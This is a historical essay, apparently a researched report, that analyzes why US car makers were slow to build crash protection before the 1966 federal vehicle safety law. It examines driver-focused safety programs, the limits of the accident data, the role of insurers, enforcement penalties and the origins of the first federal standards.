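Without figures for individual cars, people used national death rates to argue about progress. The usual measure was deaths per 100 million vehicle-miles, which by the Council's figures halved from 11.4 in 1940 to 5.7 in 1964. Over the same years, deaths per 100,000 people fell only from 26.1 to 24.9. According to the Federal Highway Administration, Nader called the mileage rate an "illusion of progress" because a motorist could drive farther without being killed but was just as likely to be killed within the year.

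Both sets of figures can be right, because deaths per person equal deaths per mile multiplied by miles driven per person. The two rates imply that travel rose from about 2,300 vehicle-miles per person in 1940 to 4,400 in 1964, which almost offset the fall in deaths per mile.

Gene Miller, the Council's statistician, told Ribicoff's subcommittee that the mileage rate measured deaths in relation to exposure, and that experts, including federal ones, had looked for a better method and found none. In a written statement, the Council conceded that a rate per person allowed comparison with other causes of death, but objected that it ignored the growth in the number of motor vehicles, "the agent of death".

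Miller was right to account for exposure, since a country that drives twice as much with the same number of deaths has made each mile safer. Nader had the better measure of the harm to public health. But better roads, slower traffic or quicker ambulances would lower both figures, so neither could show whether cars had become more crashworthy. That requires measuring how often people die in crashes of a given violence, as Cornell did.

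Politicians had drawn strong conclusions from the mileage death rate anyway. Weingroff writes that in 1947 Truman noted that the rate had dropped from 12 in 1941 to 9.8 in 1946. Truman said this had saved at least 6,500 lives and gave most of the credit to work that began with his own conference, though the rate could not show that this work had caused the drop.

Nader also told the subcommittee that the country should stop depending on a private organization for its accident statistics. He overstated how private the statistics were, since a federal office had collected the death counts behind the Council's tables. But the Council decided how to present those counts, and it did not try to break down the accident records by make and model.

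### What insurers knew

Insurance companies were better placed than any state to compare the safety of different cars. An insurer knew which car each customer owned and what it had paid out, so it had data on both injuries and the number of cars at risk. Nader accused insurers of knowing about unsafe designs for years and keeping the information from the public and their own policyholders. He also said car makers had confidentially compensated them for some claims. He thought insurers could have used what they knew to charge less for safer cars.

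The Federal Highway Administration repeats this charge but gives no figures and names no companies. A confidential settlement would show that an insurer and a car maker agreed about a particular defect, perhaps one that caused a crash rather than one that made it worse. It would not show that the insurer had a table of injury rates by model. Insurers may not have compiled one, since files kept to settle claims may not be usable for research.

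Insurers' later work shows that it was possible to compare car models using crash records. According to the National Academies, insurers publish injury claims and death rates by make and model. Computers made this much easier after the 1960s. Before then, insurers also had little financial reason to try, if Nader was right that they earned more from investments than from premiums. Liberty Mutual, which built the Survival Cars, was an exception.

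### Was the evidence missing?

Some experts who wanted safer cars thought that poor data had held back progress. Bross blamed the failure to reduce death rates largely on "a lack of cold, hard facts". At the National Academy of Engineering's symposium, Campbell said the country lacked suitable statistics on drivers, roads and vehicles. As a result, he said, people who wanted to do nothing could truthfully say they knew of no statistics showing a problem, while people who wanted sweeping change had few facts to support it and no way to tell whether it had worked.

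Haddon told the same meeting that researchers had known since early in the Second World War that a properly protected body could usually survive the forces in crashes that were still killing people. He did not think the country could wait for research it should have done long before.

By 1958, anyone who had read Cornell's work knew that people died in crashes because doors opened and because they hit hard parts of the interior. That was enough to justify better latches, belts and padding in every car, without ranking models. But the records could not provide the evidence needed to set a precise limit, such as how many inches a steering column should be allowed to move, or to tell buyers which cars were safest.

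Because of the second gap, a company that made a safer car could not use road deaths to prove it, and a company that made a dangerous one did not have to fear a published comparison. Poor data helps explain why the market put so little pressure on car makers. It does less to explain why there was no law, because Congress could have required features already supported by good evidence.

Waiting for crash records to prove that a device worked was also partly circular, because the records covered only equipment already in cars. Nobody could measure how many lives a collapsible steering column saved while no production car had one, and the belt studies were slow because so few people had belts. For new devices, somebody had to act on laboratory tests and an understanding of how people were hurt.

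Within a year, car makers had acted on Cornell's data about door latches. Cornell then measured how well the new latches worked, and several makers brought out improved ones for 1961 and 1962. But Bross doubted that facts alone would be enough. He wrote in 1960 that small changes in price or styling could reduce a company's sales, so a manufacturer willing to put safety first would need the protection of legislation and public support.

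## How safety policy came to focus on the driver

Public support for a law on car design was hard to build while most people blamed traffic deaths on drivers. Sports Illustrated's *The Safety Enigma* (1962) places most of the blame on the driver and describes the driver as the most puzzling part of the problem. This view came naturally to police and courts, whose job was to find out who had broken a rule. Between 1924 and 1946, national conferences turned it into a safety program that included little about how cars were built. Organizations with industry money then spread the program across the country.

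### From the three Es to the Action Program

According to the Federal Highway Administration's *Chapter 4* (2024), Herbert Hoover's first conference on street and highway safety, in 1924, chose eight subjects for study: statistics, traffic control, construction and engineering, city planning, insurance, education, public relations and the motor vehicle. "Engineering" was already grouped with road construction, but the vehicle was a separate subject.

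The conferences of 1924 and 1926 also produced the slogan "the three Es", for engineering, enforcement and education. Nader attacked it in *Unsafe at Any Speed* (November 1965). He wrote that the conferences had assumed cars and roads were about as good as existing technology allowed, so accidents had to come from careless or incompetent drivers. The public soon learned that enforcement and education applied to the motorist, and engineering to the highway.

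In May 1946 President Truman opened a new conference before 2,000 officials, technicians and civic leaders. According to Weingroff, Truman put aside his prepared speech to attack reckless driving. He said anybody in his home state of Missouri could buy a driver's license for 25 cents at the corner drugstore. As a senator he had tried to set federal requirements for drivers, but the bill failed in the House over states' rights. Driver licensing was in fact lax, and Truman did not need car makers to point this out.

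The President's Highway Safety Conference's *Action program and committee reports adopted by Conference* (1946) came from eight committees, on laws, accident records, education, enforcement, engineering, motor vehicle administration, public information and organized public support. No committee was devoted to car design. "Motor vehicle administration", the work of the offices that license drivers and register cars, had replaced the 1924 subject "the motor vehicle".

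The resulting Action Program asked the states for uniform traffic laws, driver education in schools, stricter enforcement, better licensing and records, publicity and safer highways. The Bureau of Public Roads, the federal road agency, issued the President's Committee for Traffic Safety's *Engineering, section of action program for highway safety* (1961). The National Safety Council later said it had helped add a section on vehicle engineering in the 1960 revision, when the program was 14 years old.

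Engineering safer roads was worthwhile. Using data from 30 states, the Bureau found that roads with full control of access had a third to a half of the accident and fatality rates of roads without it. This was partly because they had separate roadways and no crossings at grade, so a driver who made a mistake was less likely to hit another car.

### The organizations behind the program

Nader traced the 1946 Action Program to the industry-funded Automotive Safety Foundation, which had promoted standard safety programs to the states. He thought the Action Program was a larger version of these. Howard Pyle of the National Safety Council told senators in 1966 that the state programs and the Action Program both belonged to a sequence that began in 1924, before the Foundation existed. Pyle had the chronology right, so the Foundation cannot have invented the focus on drivers. But it could still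 have paid to spread safety programs that left out the car.

President Eisenhower created the President's Committee for Traffic Safety in 1954 by writing a letter to Harlow Curtice, the head of General Motors, who also chaired a business advisory group on highway safety. The Committee was to organize local support for the Action Program. Its executive director and his assistant worked in government offices and gave instructions to civil servants, but their pay came from a private organization with almost the same name. Most of that money came from the Automotive Safety Foundation and the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which insurers supported. Nader put the cost of the arrangement at about $50,000 a year.

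William Bethea, the Committee's executive director from 1954 to 1961, said its members were hostile to the federal government and "never want to talk about the vehicle". He is a better witness than Nader because he ran the office for seven years, though Nader's book is the only source here for his words. Commerce Department officials wanted to dissolve or curb the Committee because they thought it gave the public a false impression that the federal government was doing something important about highway safety. By the time Commerce sent the White House a draft order in January 1964, the Committee's chairman, the newspaper publisher William Randolph Hearst Jr., had persuaded President Johnson to keep the Committee.

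The best-known campaign of these years was Safe Driving Day, which challenged Americans in 1954 and 1955 to go a full day without an accident. The results were discouraging, according to the Federal Highway Administration. The Committee dropped the event, partly because it feared the publicity was distracting people from the Action Program.

The National Safety Council reached the most people. It had accredited 72 state and local councils, and before each holiday it forecast how many people would die on the roads. Nader observed that the Council could claim success whatever happened, since it could cite a high count as evidence that people badly needed its warnings and a low one as evidence that the warnings had worked. Daniel Patrick Moynihan, who chaired a traffic safety committee for the governor of New York, noticed that the Council's forecast of 390 deaths for one New Year's weekend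 was about 10 percent below the number expected in an ordinary period of that length.

In 1958 Moynihan's committee asked the Council to rate cars' safety features in its yearly inventory of traffic safety. The Council replied that this would be against its policy. The committee answered that it wanted the policy changed, and the correspondence ended.

### The Council's defense

Pyle replied to Nader's charges in March 1966, in a letter and statement that Federal Highway Administration historians summarize. He wrote that the industry's money made up a little over 14 percent of the $2.96 million the Council spent on traffic programs in 1965, and about 6 percent of its total income. That comes to roughly $415,000 out of $7 million. Of the Council's 201 directors, 13 worked for car makers, and six of those ran safety programs for their companies' employees. Another 14 came from related businesses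 such as tires and oil.

The Council also denied blaming drivers. It listed articles and speeches about vehicle safety going back to 1924, and argued that a driver has to cope with the car and road he has. This is fair, since the owner of a 1955 Chevrolet could start driving more carefully right away but could not give the car a collapsible steering column.

These figures are evidence against the idea that car makers had simply bought the Council. It could have survived losing 6 percent of its income, although losing 14 percent would have hurt its traffic programs. The figures do not explain why the Council refused to rate cars, since ratings would have helped buyers but angered the makers. The Council may have refused without any pressure, because its expertise was in publicity aimed at drivers, which its local councils existed to deliver.

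The Council had little evidence that the program worked. Nader reported that its staff had compared places that followed the Action Program with places that did not, and that the Council never published the results, which were negative or inconclusive. The Council answered that a larger study was nearly finished. It said that research strongly supported the engineering section, which advised road builders, but conceded that the sections on education and public information, which advised drivers, needed more research.

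### Why driver error did not settle the matter

The case for concentrating on drivers was roughly that their mistakes cause most accidents, so the way to prevent deaths is to improve their driving, and the design of the car is secondary. Even if the premise is true, the conclusion does not follow, because the number of deaths depends on both how many crashes happen and how likely each one is to kill someone. Better driving mainly reduces the number of crashes, while a crashworthy car makes each crash less deadly, whoever caused it.

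Tourin, the Cornell researcher, had estimated that keeping everyone inside the car would have prevented about a quarter of the deaths in his sample. If drivers cause nine in ten crashes, and those crashes are as deadly as the rest, a driver campaign would have to prevent 28 percent of driver-caused crashes to save as many lives. No safety slogan had been shown to prevent close to that many.

Drivers also make too many mistakes for training to eliminate. According to Gladwell's *Wrong Turn*, the average driver makes one mistake every two miles and crashes once every 61,000 miles, which is about 30,000 mistakes for each crash. Most people who crash have therefore made the kind of mistake that they and everyone else make every day, usually without harm.

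In October 1961 John Gordon, the president of General Motors, put the industry's view to the National Safety Congress. He complained about amateur engineers who believed that cars could be "virtually foolproof and crashproof" and that the federal government should regulate their design. He said it was "a perplexing combination of defeatism and wishful thinking" to give up on teaching drivers and work on harmless collisions instead.

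The charge of wishful thinking did not apply to most of what the critics wanted. Liberty Mutual had aimed for survival in crashes at 40 to 50 mph, not for an indestructible car. Cornell's researchers had asked for seat belts and stronger door latches, and General Motors had already fitted the latches. Nader later called crashworthiness a "second line of defense", which implies that some accidents will happen. He thought a civilized society should protect even "the nut behind the wheel", as well as the people in his way, from dying because of his momentary carelessness.

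The charge of defeatism had more truth, because Moynihan had called it hopeless to change the characters of millions of drivers for the sake of traffic safety. But General Motors, whose president objected to designing cars around driver error, had designed its own test roads that way. Kenneth Stonex, one of its senior researchers, had cleared all fixed objects within 100 feet of the pavement on the company's 65-mile network of test roads. He said it would be hard to commit suicide on those roadsides. Clearing a roadside makes sense only if some drivers will leave the road. Stonex wanted the public highways rebuilt on the same principle, and Nader noted that taxpayers would pay for it.

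The focus on drivers also strengthened the claim that safety was the states' responsibility, since states licensed drivers and policed the roads. Russell Brown, head of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, said in almost every speech that the state was the focal point for traffic safety. According to Nader, neither Brown nor his organization's literature mentioned vehicle design. If the car was the problem, the case for federal regulation was stronger, because a few companies sold the same models nationwide. Moynihan concluded that only the federal government was big enough to take on the industry.

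Even people with no stake in the industry came to focus on the driver. Representative Roberts's subcommittee dealt mostly with drivers and roads in its first report, and he decided that the vehicle was the key only after further hearings.

### Doubts at the Bureau of Public Roads

In February 1959 the Bureau sent Congress a study of the federal role in highway safety. Bureau staff examined the common rule that drivers cause nine in ten accidents, and that vehicles and roads each cause about half of the rest. They thought the rule might help make people more safety-conscious, but found it "of doubtful validity" for studying accidents. Driver, car and road act together, and a crash often destroys the evidence that the car was at fault.

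The Federal Highway Administration also summarizes what the Bureau made of the usual remedies.

| Measure | The Bureau's judgment in 1959 |
|---|---|
| Driver training | Studies were too poorly designed or controlled to confirm that it reduced accidents |
| Road tests and simple vision tests | They had little relation to safety. A test that caught a few accident-likely drivers would also reject many safe ones |
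| Revoking licenses through a point system | It reduced accidents, though the supporting analyses had limitations |
| Advertising campaigns | Nobody could easily tell how motorists took them, and most drivers thought themselves better than average |
| Classes for offenders | Evidence was lacking, because a driver with no later accident might just have been lucky |

The Bureau criticized cars too. It thought that styling dictated the shape of bumpers, that tail fins blocked the view behind, and that engines had far more power than drivers needed. But most of these complaints concerned avoiding accidents or the danger to pedestrians. The Bureau's staff had questioned whether drivers were to blame, but they had not made the second collision their main subject, and they still advised against direct federal intervention.

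A later Bureau analysis, apparently from the summer of 1965, tested the belief that a small group of bad drivers caused most accidents. Commerce Secretary John Connor reported that the drivers who had accidents were almost entirely different each year. Taking every driver who had two or more accidents in one year off the road would have almost no effect on the number of accidents the next year.

This can be true even if some drivers are dangerous. In a hypothetical group of 100,000 drivers, 80,000 are careful and have 5 accidents per 100 drivers each year, while 20,000 are dangerous and have 30 per 100. The dangerous drivers have 60 percent of the group's 10,000 annual accidents. If accidents happen at random at those rates, about 840 drivers will have two or more in a year, and roughly 740 of them will be dangerous. Taking all 840 off the road would prevent only about 230 of the next year's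 10,000 accidents, because more than 19,000 dangerous drivers would have had one accident or none and would still be driving.

The Bureau's finding means that one year of accidents is a poor way to identify dangerous drivers. It does not prove that all drivers are equally safe. Removing dangerous drivers was nevertheless a popular idea. *The Effect of Removing Accident Repeaters From the Road*, a study of the six-year records of some 8,000 California drivers, describes editorials that urged licensing authorities to solve the accident problem by taking "the nut behind the wheel" off the road.

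### Haddon, Moynihan and the public-health view

Moynihan's 1959 article in The Reporter, "Epidemic on the Highways", took its method from epidemiology, the study of disease in whole populations. An epidemiologist looks at the person who falls ill (the host), whatever carries the harm (the agent) and the surroundings. Moynihan wrote that in traffic these are the driver, the car and the highway. A doctor can attack the disease at any of the three points and need not start with the patient's behavior.

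He compared safety slogans to fighting typhoid by asking each family to boil its water and give up oysters, instead of cleaning the city's water supply. By his count there were 80 million drivers to persuade, but perhaps a dozen people controlled the design of American cars.

Moynihan also cited research showing that two-thirds of road deaths occurred at speeds below 50 mph, to dispute the idea that the legal speed limit separates safe driving from unsafe driving. The figure also helps the case for crashworthiness, since many of those deaths occurred at speeds at which Liberty Mutual's engineers had hoped to make crashes survivable.

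He was less careful when he repeated an estimate by the physician C. Hunter Shelden that removing dangerous features from car interiors would prevent 75 percent of deaths, or 28,500 a year. That figure is slightly higher than Kahane's count of everyone who died in cars and light trucks in 1960. Tourin's estimate of the deaths preventable by keeping people inside their cars was far lower and much better supported.

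This approach fitted William Haddon's rule that safety measures should not depend on people's continued cooperation. A steering column that yields in a crash, for example, protects a tired driver as well as an alert one. The Reason Foundation's *Trusting technology, trusting people* explains that Haddon regarded drivers as unreliable and hard to educate. In September 1966 President Johnson chose him to run the new federal safety agencies.

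Not every public-health official agreed. Chapman, a medical director in the Public Health Service, called enforcement agencies' success in reducing deaths per mile driven "truly remarkable" and wanted them to keep running traffic safety programs, though he noted that police departments and motor vehicle bureaus seldom employed an epidemiologist. The falling death rate only weakly supported his view, because it could have had other causes. In 1962 the Public Health Service was campaigning for more knowledge about drivers, with the approval of Abraham Ribicoff, then Secretary of Health, Education and Welfare. In 1965, as a senator, Ribicoff opened the hearings that put car makers on the defensive.

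### Drinking, licenses and belts

Some of the attention to drivers was well placed. In its 1959 study, the Bureau found that drinking appeared in 25 to 35 percent of the accident reports in many sets, and was a factor in up to half of fatal accidents. Keeping drunk drivers off the road protects everyone, including pedestrians, whom a padded dashboard doesn't help.

Licensing could help if states shared their records. In 1959, more than half the states did not check whether an applicant had lost a license elsewhere. A federal register later let them check. By 1966 it had handled 20 million searches, Weingroff writes, and about 120,000 had identified people whose licenses another state had revoked for drunk driving or a violation involving a death. These people were a much better target than drivers with two accidents in a year, because the register identified them by conduct known to be dangerous.

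The Council was also right about seat belts. In its reply to Nader, it called his failure to discuss belt use a major flaw, because improvements to the vehicle could not be fully effective unless people wore their belts. Many belts in Wisconsin had already gone unused. Haddon's rule favored equipment that worked without people's cooperation, but seat belts, the best device available in 1965, had to be fastened on every trip.

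Gladwell later argued that Haddon's followers had overcorrected. According to a summary of his article by IRE (2022), an organization of investigative journalists, the passive approach shifted attention from the driver to the vehicle while the American safety record slipped relative to Europe's and Australia's. His criticism concerns the decades after 1966. Before then, officials made the opposite mistake of asking drivers to wear seat belts that many cars did not have.

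## Enforcement before 1966 and what the federal Act added

Before 1966 a court could fine a careless driver and the state could take away his license, but no official had the power to penalize the carmaker if a rigid steering column killed him in a crash. Enforcing a safety standard requires a rule that binds the manufacturer, someone to test cars against it, and a penalty for failing. Every approach to crash protection before 1966 lacked at least one of these.

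### What happened when a car fell short

A company faced no penalty for ignoring an SAE recommended practice, and SAE did not test finished cars. The sellers of the seat belts that failed Consumers Union's tests in 1956 had broken no law.

State equipment laws had consequences for the dealer or the buyer, but not directly for the manufacturer. They were easy to enforce because anyone could see whether a car had belts, and the high share of Wisconsin cars with belts is good evidence that an enforceable rule could work. But an official could not tell by looking whether a belt or the floor beneath it would hold in a crash.

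State inspections did not fill that gap. The Levin Center's *Abraham Ribicoff and the Traffic Safety Hearings* reports that more than half the states had no inspection law. The inspections that did exist checked upkeep, such as whether the brakes and lights still worked, so a rigid steering column would pass every year if it was in good condition. Finding out what the column would do to a driver's chest required a crash test, and the result would apply to every car of that model. It therefore made more sense to test each model once, before it went on sale, than to inspect each owner's car afterward.

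GSA's purchasing terms came closest to attaching a penalty to a failed crash test. A manufacturer whose steering column moved back too far in the test would lose the government's order but could still sell the same car to everyone else. The threat was weak because government orders were small and brought little profit, and the terms took effect too late to matter before the 1966 Act.

Two federal laws were exceptions, though neither covered the car itself. Congress set standards for brake fluid in 1962 and for seat belts in 1963, and it provided punishment for people who knowingly and willfully broke them.

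The big makers had adopted better door latches within a year without any law, so enforcement was not always necessary. It also would not have been enough on its own. An inspector with full powers in 1960 could not have failed a car for how hard its steering wheel could hit a driver, because no standard set a limit. The lack of enforcement did the most damage where a usable specification already existed, as it did for belts from 1955.

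### The Baldwin Amendment

In 1965 Congress passed a rule on state highway safety programs without the penalty it had considered. Representative John Baldwin of California wanted every state to have a program that met uniform federal standards and covered vehicle safety as well as accident records, drivers and roads. Under the version the House passed, a state without an approved program would have lost its federal highway money, which the Secretary of Commerce would have divided among the other states.

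The threat was large because in 1964 the federal government apportioned $975 million for roads other than the Interstates, or almost $20 million for the average state.

House and Senate negotiators removed the penalty, so the law Johnson signed on August 28, 1965 said only that each state "should" have a program after the end of 1967. The Federal Highway Administration quotes the House negotiators as expecting a committee to review states' voluntary compliance from time to time. The House Public Works Committee later wrote that it had "fought bitterly" for its own version. It gave way because the same bill released money for the Interstate System, and because it thought even urging states to act was better than nothing.

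In July 1966 the committee reported that the Commerce Department had made no meaningful progress on the standards. The law was less than a year old and the states' deadline was still 17 months away, so this does not show whether states would have complied. But the committee also noted that safety organizations had spent 40 years trying to persuade state legislatures to adopt at least minimum uniform laws, with a "lamentable lack of success". Although its members described themselves as protective of states' rights, they concluded that continued reliance on voluntary action would put more Americans in crashes.

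In 1965 states had faced no financial penalty and received little help. The Highway Safety Act, which Johnson signed on the same day as the 1966 vehicle Act, restored the penalty and authorized $67 million for state programs in the first year and $100 million in each of the next two.

### From no bill to mandatory standards

Senator Ribicoff's subcommittee held 11 hearings between March 1965 and March 1966 and questioned 46 witnesses, according to the Levin Center. Its formal task was to review the federal government's role in traffic safety, which Ribicoff found was split among 16 agencies. The subcommittee could make executives explain their cars in public, but it could not order a car maker to change anything.

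As late as January 1966, Commerce Secretary Connor told business leaders in Detroit that pressure for federal action would ease to the extent that car makers showed responsible leadership.

In March 1966 the press reported that General Motors had hired private detectives to look for damaging information about Ralph Nader. The company's president, James Roche, apologized to Nader and the subcommittee at a televised hearing on March 22. The publicity made *Unsafe at Any Speed* a bestseller and turned the debate toward the car makers.

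Johnson had sent Congress his own bill on March 2, which would have allowed but not required the government to set standards for cars. Time's *Toward Safer Cars* reported that the administration had expected Congress to resist even this, but instead heard complaints that the bill was too weak and too slow. Ribicoff objected that no standard could reach the public before the 1970 models. He had some reason to distrust optional powers, since GSA had neglected its own before 1964.

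According to Helen Kahn, who covered Washington for the trade paper Automotive News, car makers first wanted no bill at all. They then proposed that they and the states set standards through VESC, the states' joint equipment commission, while the Commerce Secretary kept only discretionary authority. By the time of the House hearings, they were asking for mandatory standards but still wanted a major role for VESC.

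John Bugas, a Ford vice president, spoke for the industry before the Senate Commerce Committee that spring. He proposed that car makers police themselves through a board of four company presidents and an outside chairman. If each member had one vote, the outsider would have held one of the five. Bugas also said that fear of antitrust prosecution had kept the companies from pooling their safety information.

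The next day, TIME reported, the committee's chairman, Warren Magnuson, read out a reply from Donald Turner, the government's antitrust chief. Turner wrote that the Justice Department was investigating the companies for working together to suppress devices that reduced exhaust pollution. He added that antitrust law had not stopped them from cooperating on safety devices, or from exchanging information about standards where joint work was necessary and involved no unduly restrictive side agreements. The antitrust excuse was also weak because car makers had been working together on SAE's standards for years.

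The Justice Department also told the committee that the industry's amendments had at least six basic shortcomings. One was that working through VESC would delay new safety devices and leave their timing "largely in the hands of the industry". VESC's slow work on its tire rule supports the concern about delay. The concern about industry control is less obvious, because state officials, not car makers, sat on the commission. But VESC had almost no staff or money for research, so it would have had to rely on the car makers to tell it what they could build and when.

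State governors did not unite behind the VESC plan either. Clifford Hansen of Wyoming, speaking for a delegation that had met Johnson, said it was hard to see how the states could set the new standards. George Romney, who had run American Motors before he became governor of Michigan, wanted the states to have a major part in writing the standards and the final authority to enforce them. But the states would have struggled to enforce them, because most still had no way to crash-test a car.

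The Senate Commerce Committee sided with Ribicoff and changed the Secretary's discretion into a duty with deadlines. It approved the bill unanimously and reported it on June 23 in its *Traffic safety act of 1966* (1966). Magnuson told reporters "It's a lot tougher now", according to the New Zealand Press Association's *Safer-Car Legislation In U.S*, which described the bill as aimed mainly at injuries from the second collision.

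The Senate passed it the next day by 76 to 0, and the House passed a stronger version on August 17 by 371 to 0, according to the Association of Centers for the Study of Congress. Kahn thought House members had toughened the bill partly to avoid looking as if they had sold out to the industry. Bugas eventually called it "constructive legislation".

### How the Act worked

The *National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act of 1966* defined vehicle safety to include protection against unreasonable risk of death or injury in an accident. This put crashworthiness into federal law for new cars in general, regardless of who caused the crash.

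The Secretary of Commerce had to issue the first standards by January 31, 1967, and new and revised ones a year later. Each standard normally took effect 180 days to a year after he issued it. It had to be practicable, meet a need for safety and set objective criteria for how a vehicle or its equipment performed. Car makers had feared that officials would tell their stylists how to design cars. Performance standards partly addressed that fear, because a standard could limit the force on a driver's chest and let the maker choose the shape of the steering wheel.

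The January 1967 deadline was less than five months away, which left no time for new research, so Congress told the Secretary to base the first standards on existing ones. Much of the industry's earlier work, including any weaknesses, could now become binding. Anyone a standard would harm had 60 days to challenge it in a federal court of appeals.

Makers had to certify that each car met every applicable standard and attach a permanent label to it, but they did not need government approval before selling a model. This spared the government from testing every model but left it relying on the companies' word. To check the certifications, federal officers could enter factories, inspect records and demand technical data, and the Secretary could buy cars and test them. A maker that issued a false certificate broke the law if reasonable care would have shown that it was false.

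If a maker found a safety defect, it had to write to the first buyer by certified mail, describing the defect, the danger and the repair. The Secretary could also order such a notice after hearing the maker's side. The Act did not require makers to pay for repairs to cars that customers had already bought, although the Association of Centers for the Study of Congress says makers had to pay for repairs. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Motor Vehicle Defect Remedy Act* (1973) later proposed adding free repairs.

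Congress authorized $11 million for the vehicle program in its first fiscal year, not counting work on tires, rising to $23 million in the third. The $11 million was at least 150 times VESC's probable budget for 1966. The Secretary had to collect data on how vehicle performance affected accidents and injuries, which state police forms had seldom shown. He could also buy experimental cars and pay states or nonprofit institutions to do research. If the federal government paid more than a minimal share of the cost, the results and patents had to be open to everyone.

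In return, the Act preempted state standards that differed from federal ones on the same subject. States could still set stricter requirements for vehicles they bought for their own use, and they kept their powers on subjects that no federal standard covered.

### Four dollars a car

The Act set a penalty of up to $1,000 for each car, with a maximum of $400,000 for any related series of violations. A maker with 100,000 cars that failed a standard would therefore owe at most $4 a car. Without the cap, it could have owed $100 million. In April TIME had expected fines of "countless millions" on a year's production of a major model.

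If the maker had left padding out of 100,000 cars, at the $16 a car that Ford's padding cost in 1956, it would have saved $1.6 million. After paying the maximum fine of $400,000, it would still have been $1.2 million ahead. A company that considered only the fine would have had good reason to break the law. The Act did not define the "related series" of violations that each maximum covered, so the government might have argued for more than one maximum, but it would have needed at least four to cancel out the saving.

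Under the Act, a federal court could forbid the sale of cars that did not meet a standard, which was a stronger remedy than the fine. If a dealer had unsold cars that did not meet a standard, the manufacturer had to buy them back or supply the right parts and pay for the work. In either case, it also owed the dealer at least 1 percent of the car's price for each month the dealer waited.

The table applies these rules to a model that sells 100,000 cars a year. It assumes that the maker earns $100 on each car, as in the earlier purchasing example, and that dealers have 20,000 unsold cars, for which they paid $2,000 each.

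| Consequence | Cost to the maker | Cost per car built |
|---|---|---|
| The maximum fine | $400,000 | $4 |
| One month's delay in fixing the dealers' unsold cars, before parts and labor | $400,000 | $4 |
| A court order that loses the maker one month's sales | About $830,000 | About $8 |
| Bad publicity that cuts a year's sales by 30 percent | $3 million | $30 |

The last row uses the low end of the drop in sales of the Chevrolet Corvair, the car that Nader attacked in his first chapter. Corvair sales in the spring of 1966 were 30 to 40 percent below the previous year's, while the industry was setting records. TIME blamed bad publicity, though competition from newer models may explain part of the drop.

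Dealers probably made the ban on sales easier to enforce. A dealer who held the manufacturer's certificate was safe from penalties unless he knew that the car did not conform. Once the government told him that a model failed, he lost that protection and could owe up to $1,000 for each one he sold. A dealer with 50 on his lot could owe $50,000 if he sold them all, which was too little for the $400,000 cap to reduce. He had good reason to stop selling the model, and he could sue a manufacturer that refused to buy the cars back or fix them.

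Lawsuits by injured people were another risk. Congress had stated that meeting a federal standard did not exempt anyone from liability under common law, which judges develop through their decisions. By April 1966, people had filed more than 100 damage suits over the early Corvairs. But Nader criticized those cars for how they handled, so the suits are poor evidence that courts would have made a company pay for injuries caused by a hard dashboard.

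That spring General Motors recalled 1.5 million Chevrolets and Chevelles because slush could freeze the accelerator linkage on long drives in wet snow. It had received only five reports of stuck accelerators, and no federal law required it to pay for the repair, which cost $3 million, or $2 a car. That was more than seven times the maximum fine that Congress set a few months later. But a stuck accelerator was easy for owners and reporters to understand, and Ribicoff was asking the makers for every message about defects they had sent dealers since 1960. A company had less to fear from a steering column that moved back two inches too far, since owners would not notice the fault before a crash and might not notice it even then.

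For hidden faults of that kind, the law depended on federal officials testing cars and taking makers to court. Congress later raised the fines. The version of the law in Counsel Stack's *49 U.S.C. § 30165* allows $21,000 for each violation and up to $105 million for a related series. For the same run of 100,000 cars, that is at most $1,050 a car.

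## Weighing the five explanations

The 1966 Act put new cars under one government's authority, made standards binding, paid for research and defined safety to include protection in a crash. Because these changes came together, the improvement in cars afterward doesn't by itself show which of them mattered. Better evidence comes from cases in which only one or two of these conditions were in place, and from the first years under the Act, when some of the old weaknesses remained.

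### Testing the predictions

Split authority was probably not the main obstacle. States issued their seat belt laws separately, but the laws were binding, and in January 1964 they probably changed the cars that makers built for the whole country. GSA alone set the terms for federal cars for fifteen years, but it had no duty to act and asked for no new crash protection until Congress made it do so.

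If poor data had been holding the makers back, they should have acted soon after Cornell published its findings in December 1954. They changed door latches within a year, but they took nine years to make front belts standard, and General Motors still sold padding as an option on most of its cars in 1965. Kahane writes that John Moore of Cornell cited evidence about steering wheels in testimony to Congress in 1956. By 1962 the Cornell project had records of 19,300 injured people in cars built after 1955. Schwimmer and Wolf traced 133 of the 759 deaths in those records to the steering assembly, second only to ejection. As of 1965, no American production car had a steering column designed to collapse when the driver hit it.

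If the focus on drivers explains the failure, people who shared that focus should have neglected crash protection. The safety organizations and the 1946 Action Program fit this pattern, but General Motors fits it less well. Its engineers began designing a collapsible steering column in 1959, yet in 1961 its president, John Gordon, was still arguing in public for teaching drivers instead. The company's public position therefore did not reliably reflect what its engineers thought worth doing.

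If missing enforcement was the problem, even weak rules should have worked once they carried penalties. Wisconsin's simple belt law did work, getting belts into most new cars there. The federal program was a harder test because it began with few inspectors. Robert Brenner, acting director of the National Highway Safety Bureau (later NHTSA), told a House subcommittee that compliance work so far had been "little more than a token effort" (*Testimony of Robert Brenner*, 1969). The Bureau had no test facility of its own. Yet Kahane found that all passenger cars from the 1968 model year onward appeared to meet the federal steering standards.

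Car makers obeyed their legal duty even though hardly anyone was checking and the maximum fine could be as little as four dollars a car. Tire makers were less reliable. In 414 complete tests of new tires, the Bureau's contractors found 38 individual tires that failed, and manufacturers recalled about 83,000. So inspectors mattered, but before 1966 the lack of any duty to protect occupants had done more damage than the lack of inspectors.

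### Where the first federal standards came from

If the standards that industry engineers wrote had been too weak to help anyone, making them compulsory should have accomplished little. The first federal standards are nearly a direct test of this, because the government had no time to write new ones. The Commerce Department proposed them in the Federal Register (1966) on December 3, less than three months after Johnson signed the Act. Bunch and Kubacki list the origin of each of the 22 standards that the department and its successor adopted for passenger cars.

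| Origin | Standards | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| GSA's purchasing standards | 16, one of them combined with an SAE standard | Steering columns, door latches, seats, belt anchorages |
| SAE standards alone | 2 | Windshield defrosting, brake hoses |
| American Standards Association | 1 | Safety glass |
| Commerce Department's belt regulation | 1 | Seat belt strength |
| What makers already did | 1 | Which seats had belts |
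| No supporting research | 1 | Wheel nuts and discs |

SAE's share was larger than the table suggests, since GSA had taken many of its test methods from SAE. The car makers' trade association also sent the government a list of 11 standards it was willing to accept. At least five of the 22 standards required features the makers had already generally adopted, including safety glass and stronger door latches. The law mainly stopped companies from removing those features.

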